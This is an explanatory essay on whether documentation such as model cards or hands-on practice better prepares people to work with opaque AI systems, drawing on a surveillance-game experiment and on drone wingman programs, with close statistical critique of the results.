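# Documentation or hands-on exposure: which better prepares people to work with an AI system whose decision logic they cannot see?

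## What does it mean to prepare someone for a system they cannot see into?

An opaque system is one whose users see what it does but not the rule or computation that produces its behavior. Pilots, drivers, doctors and analysts all work with such systems. Preparing them usually means giving them something to read, letting them work with the system for a while before much depends on the result, or both.

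The US Air Force faces this problem now. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A Fury, in flight. Stassis reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026) that the pilot gave high-level directives, and that software aboard the Fury interpreted them and carried out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Fury is a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone that flies as wingman to a crewed fighter. The Air Force has ordered two such designs into production, and F-22 pilots are expected to be the first to control them from the air, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*.

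If the pilot tells the drone to search an area and it turns north when the pilot expected south, it may have detected a threat, be heading for the densest group of contacts, or have misread the order. Each explanation calls for a different response, but the turn looks the same from the cockpit. The pilot will also have little time to work out which explanation is right. The general whom Trevithick quotes worries that pilots already have more information than they can handle. The pilot will therefore act on whatever they believed about the software before the flight.

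Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that virtually every system, even a simple hand tool, takes some training or familiarity to use. A few guidelines are enough where mistakes have minor consequences, but Wood argues that medicine and war, where decisions are fast and can kill, require more than a list of dos and don'ts.

### Two kinds of opacity

Sometimes a system's designer knows its decision rule but the user does not. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, built such a system for an experiment that compared giving participants a document, a practice round or neither. In their simulated surveillance game, a person and a software agent each fly an aircraft and identify targets. Left to itself, the agent flies to the nearest target that fits its current search priorities, which two formulas update during the game. Programmers wrote all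 of this logic by hand, but participants without the document saw only an aircraft changing course.

Secrecy can have the same effect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical model for criminal sentencing that any reviewer with the right training could assess if it were not protected as a trade secret.

Large neural networks are opaque for a different reason. Training adjusts an enormous number of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit the data. An engineer can print out every weight, but nobody can turn the printout into a rule that a person could follow. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the training process is also obscure, even to people with full access to it, because networks share properties with complex natural systems, such as sensitivity to small differences at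 the start. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) concludes that the opacity comes from the mathematics of these models, so better documentation would not remove it.

The distinction goes back at least to Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which separates three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, users' lack of technical training, and machine learning itself, including the scale at which it works. Somebody still knows the rule in the first two cases, but nobody does in the third, because optimization over very many dimensions does not reduce to reasoning on a human scale. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this a cognitive mismatch.

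Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make a slightly different distinction. They call a system opaque "in practice" when it is understandable but not by this user, and opaque "in principle" when no user or developer can understand it. Opacity in practice includes a network that an expert could follow in any part but could never get through as a whole. They think nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Someone preparing operators can use the cruder test of whether anyone could write the rule down.

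If someone can explain how the system makes decisions, a document can include that explanation, though readers may skip it, forget it or fail to apply it during a mission. If nobody can, the document can only describe the system's purpose, its training data, its accuracy in tests and the conditions in which it failed.

Documentation is still useful when it only records how a system behaves. If a target recogniser often misses vehicles under snow, a pilot who reads this before a first winter flight learns something that might otherwise take months to find out. Testers collected this record by watching the recogniser from outside, much as the pilot will, but over far more cases. If nobody tested the recogniser in fog, the record gives the pilot little help there. Flying with the recogniser has the same limitation, since the pilot also sees only its behaviour, and in fewer cases.

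A supplier's claim that nobody can explain a system warrants suspicion. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers can use technical opacity to avoid accountability, and that choosing an explainable model may often reduce performance only slightly. An operator who gets a thin manual should at least know whether the system's decision rule cannot be known or simply hasn't been published.

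### Reading, trying and practising

Documentation is written material about a system that people read before using it, such as a car's manual. A newer example is the model card, a short standard document that describes what an AI model does, how it was tested and where it is weak. Bowers and colleagues gave some of their participants six pages that followed this pattern and covered how the agent planned its path, how it made decisions and what it was good and bad at.

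Hands-on exposure means working with the system, or a simulation of it, without anyone choosing or explaining the cases that come up, as when a new owner drives a car for a week without reading the manual. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes something close to this. Operational airmen, not engineers or test pilots, controlled the Fury prototypes in an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base, and their commander called it "learning by doing". NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* describes a simulator exercise in which F-35 pilots worked with simulated drone wingmen. Neither event fully fits the definition, because planners choose what happens in military exercises.

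Guided practice is practice on chosen cases with feedback, designed to teach particular facts about the system or skills in using it. An instructor might set up the snow-covered vehicles on purpose, let the pilot trust the recogniser, and then show what it missed. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of practising an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. Some participants got early guidance on how to use the AI's help, and others learned at their own pace. The guided participants worked with the AI much more robustly and tended to score higher. Both groups practised, so practice alone can't explain the difference. In any comparison between reading and doing, "doing" therefore covers two different treatments, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

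When any of these methods work, they do so by changing a person's mental model, or working beliefs about how a system behaves and why. For example, an operator might believe that the surveillance agent goes for the closest target, or that it goes for the biggest cluster. Either belief may be wrong, but it will still guide what the operator does next. Even operators with no preparation have a mental model, built from guesses and from other machines they have used.

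### What "better prepared" can mean

To ask which method prepares people better is to ask several questions at once. Researchers in this field measure at least six things.

| Outcome | What it asks | How an experimenter can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Does the person, working with the system, do the job well? | Points, time, errors, damage |
| Choice of strategy | How does the person divide the work? | Which tasks they delegate and how closely they control the system |
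| Appropriate reliance | Does the person accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong? | Acceptance rates, with right and wrong outputs counted separately |
| Correct prediction | Does the person know what the system will do? | A prediction test, which describes a situation and asks what the system will do in it |
| Comprehension | Does the person know the rule or cause well enough to handle cases unlike those already seen? | Questions about new kinds of case, and about reasons |
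| Felt understanding | Does the person think they understand? | Questionnaires and interviews |

Performance and reliance often don't rise and fall together. Reliance is how often a person accepts the system's output or delegates to it, and over-reliance is doing so when the system is wrong. If a decision aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, a user who accepts every recommendation makes 90 correct decisions. A second user, who catches five of the ten errors but wrongly overrules five good recommendations, also makes 90. Yet the first user relies on the aid in all ten cases where it fails, and the second in only five. This difference doesn't show in their scores, but it matters if one of those failures would bring down an aircraft.

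Feeling that you understand a system is the least reliable sign that you are prepared to work with it. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies expert committee's review of research on people working with AI, cites studies in which a system's explanations of itself raised people's trust even when they gave no meaningful new information. The committee warns that this can lead to over-reliance. A training course could easily have the same effect, with trainees leaving confident that they understand the system and rating the course highly when nobody has checked whether they can predict what the system will do.

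Correct prediction is firmer evidence, since the system's actual behaviour settles who is right, although a person can predict correctly for the wrong reason.

So a method may do better on one outcome and worse on another. In the experiment by Bowers and colleagues, the groups earned similar average scores but differed in their strategies and in how they understood the agent. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that preparation made no difference.

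How much an employer should want operators to understand the system depends on the job. For a task that rarely varies, performance may be all that matters, and an operator who gets good results from a crude mental model is well enough prepared. Understanding becomes worth teaching when conditions change, or when the operator is the last person who could stop a mistake.

### Knowing the task and knowing the teammate

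Familiarization is any preparation that teaches a person how a particular teammate or system behaves. The idea comes from research on training human teams, which Bowers and colleagues describe as separating taskwork, the technical and procedural knowledge a job requires, from teamwork. Teamwork consists of general processes, such as roles and communication protocols, and familiarity with one's actual teammates. The National Academies committee likewise holds that teams need training on their teammates, their teamwork processes and their task. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) make a related division of a team's shared mental model into a task model (goals and processes) and a team model (roles and expectations).

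Knowing a teammate is different from knowing the equipment and procedures. A first officer may know the aircraft and every checklist but, having never flown with today's captain, not know that this captain goes quiet when overloaded. Further study of the aircraft wouldn't reveal this, and knowing it won't help with tomorrow's captain. Bowers and colleagues report that familiarity correlates strongly with performance in human teams. The correlation doesn't show how much familiarity improves performance, since teams that do well may also stay together longer.

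Human teams have established ways of learning about each other's work. In cross-training, each member learns the others' duties. In perturbation training, an instructor deliberately disrupts the task so that the team has to adapt. The National Academies committee notes that perturbation training has sometimes outperformed cross-training in direct comparisons, but it considered whether either method carries over to AI teammates an open question. Cross-training seems harder to transfer. A pilot who takes over the drone's job for an afternoon can learn what the job demands, but may not learn how the software does it, because the software may use a rule no pilot would.

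AI teammates are harder to get to know mainly because people fill the gaps in their knowledge of a colleague by assuming that the colleague sees and reasons roughly as they do. That assumption is usually good enough for another person, but with software it can fail anywhere, and the software's behaviour may give no warning beforehand. Bowers and colleagues infer that people may need to be told explicitly how an AI teammate makes decisions, whereas they could guess how a human teammate does.

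Expectations add to the difficulty. The National Academies committee cites research in which people often wanted AI teammates to be at least as good as human ones, a standard that the systems of the time could not meet. Similarly, in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, a Navy tactics instructor says that aviators must be able to trust a drone wingman as much as a human one. Parts of the committee's 2022 assessment are now dated, notably its concern about agents that cannot handle natural language. But people are probably more tempted to assume that a machine thinks like a colleague when it talks fluently.

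A human wingman's habits change slowly, and the rest of the squadron can watch it happen, but new software can change a drone's behaviour between one flight and the next. Both the manual and the pilot's experience then apply to the old version. The National Academies committee therefore expects that trainers will have to keep reassessing their courses. Wood and Rebera note that when developers retrain a system every few weeks or months, a new version may replace the old one before even experts have finished reviewing it.

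## What happened when a document and a practice round were compared directly?

Bowers and colleagues recruited 60 people for their surveillance game and split them into three groups of 20. The document group read the six-page model card, the practice group played a training round alongside the agent, and the control group got no introduction to the agent. Everyone then played four scored rounds with it. The researchers recorded scores and commands, gave participants questionnaires and a short quiz, and interviewed them afterwards.

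The training round is a fair example of hands-on exposure because participants could try whatever they were curious about. Bowers and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in May 2025, and a reviewed version appeared that August at RO-MAN, an IEEE conference on robots that work with people.

### Two aircraft and a map full of ships

The game is based on a simulator that the same laboratory, Georgia Tech's Cognitive Engineering Center, built for an earlier experiment. *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) describes an intelligence analyst who shares an aircraft with an autonomous pilot off the coast of San Diego. The two have to find enemy ships among fishing boats and cargo vessels. A long-range camera shows a ship's class, but they must get close enough to use a high-resolution camera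 to learn how much of a threat it poses. The crew tries to avoid damage by staying out of the weapon zones around enemy ships.

In gt-cec's *MAISR*, the laboratory's public code for the later, two-aircraft game, the human steers a dark blue aircraft by clicking on the map while a light blue one flies itself. The team has to identify the targets and the weapons they carry, and identifying the weapons is the dangerous part.

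Priorities narrow the agent's choice of nearest target by setting what to look for (targets or weapons) and where to look. Two formulas can set these priorities. One is a rule of thumb for risk, and the other depends on how densely targets are packed, with a threshold of seven. A cluster just below the threshold looks much like one just above it.

Players choose how much of this to leave to the agent. In Auto mode, the formulas set the priorities and the agent does the rest. In Priorities mode, the player sets them, for instance by telling the agent to identify weapons in one half of the map, and the agent still chooses its route between ships. In Override mode, the player can send the agent to a particular point.

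### What the points reward

A team earned 600 points for identifying all the targets and up to 700 more for the health left in the human's aircraft at the end of the round. A player who avoided every weapon zone and left all the weapons to the agent would therefore score 1,300 points if the team identified every target and the player's aircraft took no damage. Players who delegated all the risk typically scored about that.

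To score much more, a team had to finish early. The largest time bonus anyone earned was 1,260 points for finishing 84 seconds ahead, or 15 points a second. But the game awarded this bonus only to teams that had identified every target and every weapon, and the agent couldn't get through all the weapons alone before time ran out. To earn the bonus, the human had to go in too, which put some of the 700 points at risk.

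That did not always raise a player's score. If the health bonus shrinks in proportion to damage, a player who loses 40 per cent of their health and finishes 30 seconds early gets 600 + 420 + 450 = 1,470 points. A player who loses 60 per cent and finishes ten seconds early gets 600 + 280 + 150 = 1,030, and would have scored more by staying away. Bowers and colleagues report that many participants lost more points through damage than they gained by finishing early, though the best players collected both bonuses.

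### What preparation changed

Compared with the control group, both prepared groups more often told the agent to identify weapons (p = 0.021) and less often told it to identify targets (p = 0.0007). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if preparation had no effect, and the researchers counted values below 0.05 as significant.

The document group divided the work most sharply. Its members tended to identify targets themselves and leave the weapons entirely to the agent. Consistent with this, the agent identified a larger share of the weapons in their rounds, but the difference was significant only in the first two rounds (p = 0.0199), not over all four (p = 0.115).

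Handing over the weapons makes sense under the scoring because damage to the agent doesn't reduce the human's 700 points. The control group also began to work this out, but later. The groups differed most in the first two rounds, and their strategies had become more similar by the last two, so preparation seems to have saved people a couple of rounds of trial and error. That is a small gain in a game, but it might be the main reason to prepare a pilot whose first few flights with a drone could go badly wrong.

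All three groups liked Priorities mode best and spent more than 70 per cent of their time in it. This fits what Agbeyibor and colleagues heard from the 27 people in the earlier experiment, who each flew with four kinds of autopilot. Those participants disliked the autopilot that could reject their waypoints without explanation, and clearly preferred the one that left them in charge of navigation and helped them keep out of weapon zones. People in both experiments apparently wanted to set the goals and leave the details to the software.

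The groups differed in their use of the other two modes. The document group used Override more than the others (p = 0.031) and Auto less (p = 0.025), while the practice group used Auto more, especially in the first two rounds (p = 0.014). One might have expected the reverse, since the document explained how the agent made its decisions and so should have made its readers the most comfortable leaving it alone.

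The interviews suggest a reason for this. Six people in the document and control groups said they hesitated to use Auto because they didn't understand it and weren't willing to experiment in a scored round. The document evidently didn't give every reader the confidence to use Auto. Many in the practice group had already experimented with it in an unscored round.

Eight members of the practice group called Auto mode effective, compared with two in the other groups, but this doesn't show that they were right to like it. The amount of control people exerted made no significant difference to their scores. The practice group also used Auto less in the later rounds (p = 0.05, right at the threshold). Perhaps the training round made Auto familiar enough to try, and people then learned during the scored rounds that they preferred something else.

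Preparation explains only part of how people handled the agent. Some participants never sent it a command in four rounds. Seven others steered it constantly by waypoint and neglected their own aircraft. These players often became overwhelmed and took heavy damage, and some failed the round. Bowers and colleagues wonder whether personality explains this, and whether the same traits are common among people who choose high-stakes careers. A manual or practice round that works for the average trainee could still leave people like these unprepared.

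Where the two aircraft flew had little to do with preparation either. Most people in every group split the map in half with the agent. Fewer people searched side by side with it, which tended to produce low scores. Both high and low scorers split the map.

Some of the differences between groups may be flukes. The researchers applied the same 0.05 threshold to more than a dozen tests, and running more tests makes it likelier that a few will pass by luck. A strict correction for twelve tests would lower the threshold to about 0.004, and of the differences described here, only the drop in commands to identify targets meets it. We can be fairly confident that prepared people divided the work differently from the start, but much less certain about exactly who preferred Override or Auto.

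### Did the document hold people back?

| Group | Preparation | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 1,275 | 236 |
| Document | Six-page model card | 1,287 | 140 |
| Practice | One training round | 1,295 | 253 |

The largest gap between the means is 20 points, which a team could make up by finishing 1.3 seconds sooner. This result does not refute the hypothesis about performance, although Bowers and colleagues conclude that it does. The standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the mean, are so large that with only 20 people in a group, preparation would have to change scores by something like 200 points for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the effect. The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of 100 points.

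Their more interesting claim is that the document group's scores varied little because readers stuck too firmly to the safe strategy to reach the highest scores. This is plausible, since someone who delegates every risk ends up near 1,300 and can't go much higher, and most of the players who did so had read the document.

But the evidence for a narrower spread is weak. The researchers compared the three groups with Levene's test, which checks whether scores typically lie further from the middle in some groups than in others. The result was p = 0.184, meaning that if preparation had no effect on spread, differences at least this large would still appear in about 18 out of 100 experiments. A few unusually good or bad players in the other two groups could account for much of the difference in spread in the table.

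The scores across rounds don't support the claim that the document kept people in a cautious strategy. The document group improved more steadily than the other two. Its scores fell less between the second and third rounds, and it did best of the three in the fourth. One round with groups this small doesn't prove much, but if the document had held scores down, the effect should have been clearest by then, once the other groups had had time to learn how to win both bonuses.

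The cautious players were not clearly making a mistake. All three means lie within 25 points of the 1,300 that full delegation yields. The practice group was more willing to take risks and averaged 1,295, so its gambles seem to have lost about as many points as they won. Gambling still makes sense for a player who wants the top score, but a squadron trying to avoid losing pilots might prefer the document group's results, which offer about the same average with fewer disasters if the narrower spread is real.

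The six pages described what the agent was good and bad at, which comes close to recommending a division of labour. Readers who adopted that division and stopped looking for a better one may have been following the implied advice. A model card that also explained when it is worth going in alongside the agent might have produced bolder players. So even if the effect is real, it could come from the content of this particular document, and reading documentation may not in itself make people cautious.

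### Effort, frustration and what people said

The practice group reported significantly more effort (p = 0.016) and frustration (p = 0.027) than the other groups on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Its overall workload scores were only slightly higher, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). Situation awareness, or how well people understood what was happening around them in the game, was similar in all three groups.

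People who had a practice round may have been more frustrated because of the way they played. Frustration tended to be higher when the human had identified more weapons than the agent, when the two aircraft had taken more damage, and when the team had finished early. All of these go with bold play, including bold play that succeeds. Tiredness is another possible cause, since the practice group had already played a round with the agent before scoring began. A trainer who judged the two methods by how comfortable people felt afterwards would have rated the practice round lower, though it didn't visibly hurt anyone's score.

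The interviews revealed a difference that did not show up in the scores. Eight people in the document group repeatedly explained the agent's actions by its internal processes, compared with four in the other groups. Practice participants mostly described its behaviour; 15 of them did this, compared with 11 in the control group and eight in the document group. Someone explaining the agent's internal processes might say that it went north because the nearest ship on its list was there, while someone describing its behaviour might say that it usually sweeps along the top of the map first. Four people in the control group, but only one in each of the others, regarded the agent as a black box.

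Bowers and colleagues take this to mean that the document group understood the agent's design better. That may be right, but people who have just read six pages about internal processes are likely to talk about them whether or not they can use what they read. The quiz was a more direct test of understanding, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly.

Many participants said in the interviews that they had wanted to know how the agent made decisions, so that they could predict it, and where it was stronger or weaker than they were, so that they could decide who should do what. The model card supplied both. The practice group inferred much of the same information by watching the agent, which helps explain why the two groups divided the work so similarly.

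### Reading first, then playing

Eight people in the document group also said they needed a round or two before they could use the model card. This shows the main problem with treating the experiment as a contest between documentation and hands-on exposure: the document group got both. Its members read six pages and then worked with the agent for four rounds, during which they could watch it, experiment and correct their beliefs. The practice group had five rounds and no document, and even the control group had four rounds. The experiment therefore compares three ways of starting. Everyone went on learning from the same agent, so it is not surprising that their strategies converged.

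The first scored round comes closest to comparing the methods themselves. At that point the document group had only read about the agent, the practice group had played one round with it, and the control group was meeting it for the first time. By the start of the fourth round, everyone had at least three rounds of experience, so their original preparation was a much smaller part of what they knew. The mean scores in the table average over all the rounds, so they would tend to understate any early advantage that a group later lost.

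It would also help to compare the practice group's first scored round with the control group's second, since each group had by then played exactly one round with the agent. If the groups played alike, the training round taught no more than an ordinary round would have, and its only benefit was to spare people a poor score while they learned. If they played differently, the freedom to experiment probably mattered. Participants' comments about Auto mode suggest the second possibility. Control participants could have tried Auto in their first round, but some thought it too risky.

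Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation, structured training with the agent and free exploration. This is a sensible guess, since in their experiment the document got people to a workable strategy fastest and the practice round got them to try things. However, no group received the combination, and the benefits may not simply add up. Someone who has read that the agent is the better choice for weapons might spend the practice round confirming it and never try Auto. Or people who have read the document might know what to look for, and so learn more from one round than they otherwise would from three. A fourth group, given both the document and the training round, would have helped settle this.

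The nearest follow-up from the same laboratory tackled a different problem. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor*, the November 2025 announcement of a thesis by one of the four co-authors, summarises another multi-agent surveillance experiment. It varied how much the software revealed to the human, using a scheme called Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency. The thesis holds that people need to understand an autonomous system's actions, plans, reasoning, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. More transparency improved performance and team fluency.

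Neither the document nor the practice round produced a detectable gain in average scores. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but transparency might plausibly work better than a model card because an agent can display its reasons at the moment it turns. A player who has only read about those reasons must remember the right rule and recognise that it applies while flying another aircraft.

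## Did the operators learn how the agent chose its targets and paths?

The agent's rule could help only players who understood it. The experiment's most direct test of that understanding was a three-question quiz.

To predict where the agent will go next, a player has to work out which ships are eligible, then which of those is nearest. Suppose the player has told the agent to search only the southern half of the map, and the closest unidentified ship is just north of the dividing line. The agent skips that ship and flies to the nearest unidentified one in the south. A player who believes the agent always goes to the nearest ship would wrongly expect it to fly to the northern one.

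Auto mode is harder because there the two formulas determine which ships are eligible. Clusters of six and eight targets fall on opposite sides of the density threshold, so they can lead to different priorities, and therefore different targets, even if the same ship is nearest to the agent.

Judging by how Bowers and colleagues interpret the scores, the second quiz question was about the agent's path and the other two were about how it selects targets.

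| Question | Control | Document | Practice | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target selection) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 19 (47.4%) | 30 of 59 |
| 2 (path) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 17 of 19 (89.5%) | 48 of 59 |
| 3 (target selection) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 9 of 19 (47.4%) | 24 of 59 |
| Mean score out of 3 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 | |

The head counts here are calculated from the percentages that Bowers and colleagues report. The practice group's 47.4 and 89.5 per cent match 9 and 17 people out of 19, but no whole number out of 20, so one member of the group apparently has no quiz score. The counts also reproduce all three mean scores.

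### Most people got the path right

The practice group did best on the path question, and Bowers and colleagues point out that it outperformed even the people who had read about path planning. But the lead was small, at 17 of 19 against 16 of 20. If two members of the practice group had answered differently, the document group would have been ahead. If the two groups understood paths equally well, a gap at least this large would still appear in about two experiments out of three.

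Fifteen of the 20 control group members answered the path question correctly with no introduction to the agent. Paths may be easy to work out during play, or the right answer may be what most people would guess about any aircraft looking for ships, in which case the question measured common sense as much as learning. Giving the same question to people who had never seen the agent would show which explanation is right.

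### Hardly anyone seems to have learned target selection

On the two selection questions combined, the control group answered 15 out of 40 correctly, the document group 21 out of 40 and the practice group 18 out of 38. Bowers and colleagues conclude that the practice group typically did not understand how the agent selected its targets. The same is true of the document group, which is more surprising because that group had read an explanation of how the agent made its decisions. The practice group had to infer the selection rule from an aircraft's movements.

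The scores don't show whether readers skimmed the explanation, forgot it or couldn't apply it. These problems have different remedies. A shorter document might help people who skim, while people who can't apply a rule probably need worked examples.

The scores are hard to judge without knowing how many answer options each question had, and gt-cec's public description of the game does not include the quiz. If every question had two options, guessing would give an average of 1.5 out of 3, which is exactly the control group's score. On the first question, 30 of 59 people answered correctly, which is also about what guessing would produce with two options. With three options, guessing would produce only about 20 correct answers, so 30 would mean that some people had learned something.

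Even with two answer options, the control group's average of 1.5 would not mean that its members guessed on every question. Random guessing would produce 15 or more correct answers out of 20 on the path question only about once in 50 tries. The group's average was only 1.5 because it answered less than half correctly on target selection.

Its six correct answers out of 20 on the third question may even reflect a wrong belief rather than ignorance, since people who believe a false rule can score below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The evidence is thin, however. Guessing would produce a score this low about 6% of the time, so one such result among the nine in the table is unremarkable.

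People could evidently work with the agent without knowing how it picked its targets. To hand over the dangerous job of identifying weapons, a player needs to know that the agent can do it and that damage to the agent carries no penalty. Knowing which ship the agent will approach next matters much less, at least until the player has to fly through the same area or explain why the agent turned unexpectedly.

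### Why a path might be easier to learn than a choice

One hypothesis is that the game reveals more of what players need to answer the path questions than the target questions. The agent's path is visible for the whole round, so a player who glances at it every few seconds sees the same habit repeatedly. Players can see the selection rule at work only when the agent picks a new target, and many of those choices teach them nothing because almost any rule would favor the nearest ship. The threshold is even harder to learn because its effect is visible only when the number of clustered targets crosses seven. Even then, players just see the agent turn, and nothing on the map connects the turn to the count.

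The way people played would have made this worse. All three groups mostly used Priorities mode, which does not involve the formulas, the part of the rule that is hardest to infer. Someone could play all four rounds attentively and hardly ever see the formulas affect what the agent did.

The quiz can't confirm this hypothesis, since the selection questions may have been harder or more confusingly worded. But researchers could test it with existing tools. The game's code can record the state of play every five seconds, and a setting called the seed fixes where the ships are and how dangerous each one is. Researchers could give everyone the same maps, count how often the agent crossed the threshold while each person was playing, and check whether people who saw more crossings did better on the selection questions. If they did no better, lack of exposure would be a poor explanation.

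*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an earlier experiment, offers some indirect support. What people learned about a game-playing agent, which had itself learned by trial and error, depended on what their display showed. Participants who saw the rewards that the agent attached to different outcomes often mentioned that it was trying to maximise its score. Those who saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's decision, were better at noticing that the agent behaved differently when it predicted that it would die.

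Results in that experiment also varied markedly from one situation to another. That is a reason for caution about a quiz with two selection questions, since a different pair might have given the surveillance players much higher or lower scores. There was also no evidence that participants improved over time with any of the explanations, so a few more rounds of play would not necessarily have taught the surveillance players the selection rule.

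Even an agent's makers can't see some causes of its behavior without investigating. The agent in the 2019 experiment showed what the researchers called paranoia, and they had to investigate before they could trace it to an algorithm that learns while it explores. The surveillance agent's formulas are far simpler, but a player who sees only the aircraft would similarly have to work out why the agent acts as it does.

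### What 20 people per group can show

The two prepared groups scored about a third of a question higher than the control group. The test comparing all three groups gave p = 0.37, and Bowers and colleagues correctly say that they cannot reject the hypothesis of no difference. They were less careful about performance, where they treated a similar result as a refutation.

A p-value of 0.37 means that the data would not be unusual if preparation had no effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the same data might be equally unsurprising if there were a substantial effect, and that in a small study even a large effect can be "drowned in noise". Many readers will still misread p = 0.37 as showing that preparation taught people nothing. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies,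 found that misreadings of p-values are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

With 20 people in each of two groups, an experiment has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.9 standard deviations. The percentages in the table imply that quiz scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 of a question, assuming that a person's answers to different questions were independent. Preparation would therefore have had to raise the average score by about 0.7 of a question, twice the difference found, to have a good chance of being detected.

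If the true benefit is a third of a question, as observed, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in four. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would require more than 80 people per group.

A confidence interval is more informative than the p-value here because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. On the same assumption, the 95 per cent interval for the document group's advantage over the control group runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.9 of a question. So the document may have slightly confused people, or it may have helped them answer almost one more question out of three, which would be a large benefit from six pages.

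The scores of 1.85 and 1.84 are nearly identical, but either reading or practice could still teach noticeably better than the other. The interval for the difference extends about half a question in each direction.

Bowers and colleagues nevertheless conclude that practice left people with a less developed mental model of the agent. The quiz results don't support this, since the 19 people in the practice group gave 35 correct answers and the 20 in the document group gave 37. The researchers base their conclusion on the interviews, in which document readers talked more about the agent's internal processes. On the two questions about the most important of those processes, document readers did about as well as if they had guessed between two answers.

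Several small experiments can together provide strong evidence. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives the example of five studies that each find p = 0.10. None is significant alone, but combined they give p = 0.01. A longer quiz would also help. With three questions, one lucky guess raises a person's score by a third of the scale, and a dozen questions would take each participant only a few more minutes.

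### When prior knowledge of AI seemed to hurt

Bowers and colleagues had expected people with experience of AI or machine learning to do better on the quiz. Among participants who had read the document or played the practice round, those with experience did worse, averaging 1.45 against 2.11 for those without. In the control group, experienced people did better, averaging 1.69 against 1.14.

If we take these figures at face value, preparation raised newcomers' scores by almost a whole question and lowered the scores of people who already knew about AI by about a quarter of a question.

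The paper's explanation is that experienced people had preconceptions about how such hand-written rules behave, and that these did not always fit the agent. This is plausible in itself, since a programmer who has written many simple game agents might assume that this one always takes the nearest target and stop looking for anything more complicated.

The control group's results are hard to explain by preconceptions. Its members received no information that could have corrected a preconception, so preconceptions should have hurt them at least as much. Yet the experienced people in that group did better than the others. The explanation could still hold if preparation made the preconceptions worse, perhaps because experienced people skimmed a document they thought they could have written themselves, but that is also a guess.

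Chance is a simpler explanation. The control group's averages fit only one split of its 20 people, 13 with AI experience and seven without, so the figure of 1.14 comes from seven people who gave eight correct answers in total. Two more correct answers would have raised it to 1.43 and halved the gap. Bowers and colleagues report p = 0.11 and call the trend weak. The study also did not assign AI experience at random, so people who had it may have differed in other ways that affected their scores.

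Experienced participants told the agent to identify weapons 25 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the others, though this difference too could easily be chance (p = 0.192). The experienced participants also wanted more technical information about the agent. Bowers and colleagues suggest that future work could match the technical level of the material to the reader, which seems sensible even if the quiz result was due to chance.

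Some people without AI experience wrongly assumed that every machine-learning system keeps learning while people use it. This agent followed fixed rules, but its formulas updated its priorities during a round. A player who expected it to learn could easily have taken such a change as proof that it was adapting to them, and would have seen more apparent proof in further rounds. A sentence in the model card explaining that the agent does not learn during play could prevent this misunderstanding.

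## Why can someone predict a system correctly and still misunderstand it?

A mental model can be wrong and still give the right answer most of the time. The surveillance agent flies to the nearest ship that fits its current priorities, but a player might believe it flies to the nearest ship of any kind. Suppose both rules lead to the same ship in 90 per cent of ordinary situations. The player would then predict the agent's move correctly in 90 per cent of those situations without knowing how it chooses.

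A quiz on three randomly chosen situations would usually miss the mistake, because the chance that the two rules agree in all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. If half of a class holds the true rule and half holds the wrong one, everyone in the first half and about 73 per cent of the second half would get a perfect score. About 42 per cent of the people with perfect scores would have the rule wrong. The quiz would need 29 random questions to cut the chance that someone with the wrong rule gets a perfect score to below 5 per cent.

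A better question uses a diagnostic case, where the true rule and a plausible wrong rule give different predictions. Here, that means a map on which the nearest ship lies just outside the area the agent has orders to search. Someone who believes the wrong rule and applies it consistently will get every such question wrong.

A few diagnostic questions are better than one, because people also make careless mistakes and guess. With four questions and two possible answers to each, someone who knows the rule should get all four right, someone who is guessing will average two, and someone with the wrong rule will get none. A score of zero can help a trainer because it suggests a specific wrong belief to correct.

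Hands-on experience can also fail to expose the wrong rule. A player who watches ten of the agent's choices has a 35 per cent chance of seeing nothing that contradicts it, and may dismiss a single contradiction as a glitch. The 90 per cent accuracy also depends on the mix of situations. If the next mission divides the map into small sectors, so that the rules disagree in 40 situations out of 100, a player who still believes the wrong rule will be right only 60 per cent of the time.

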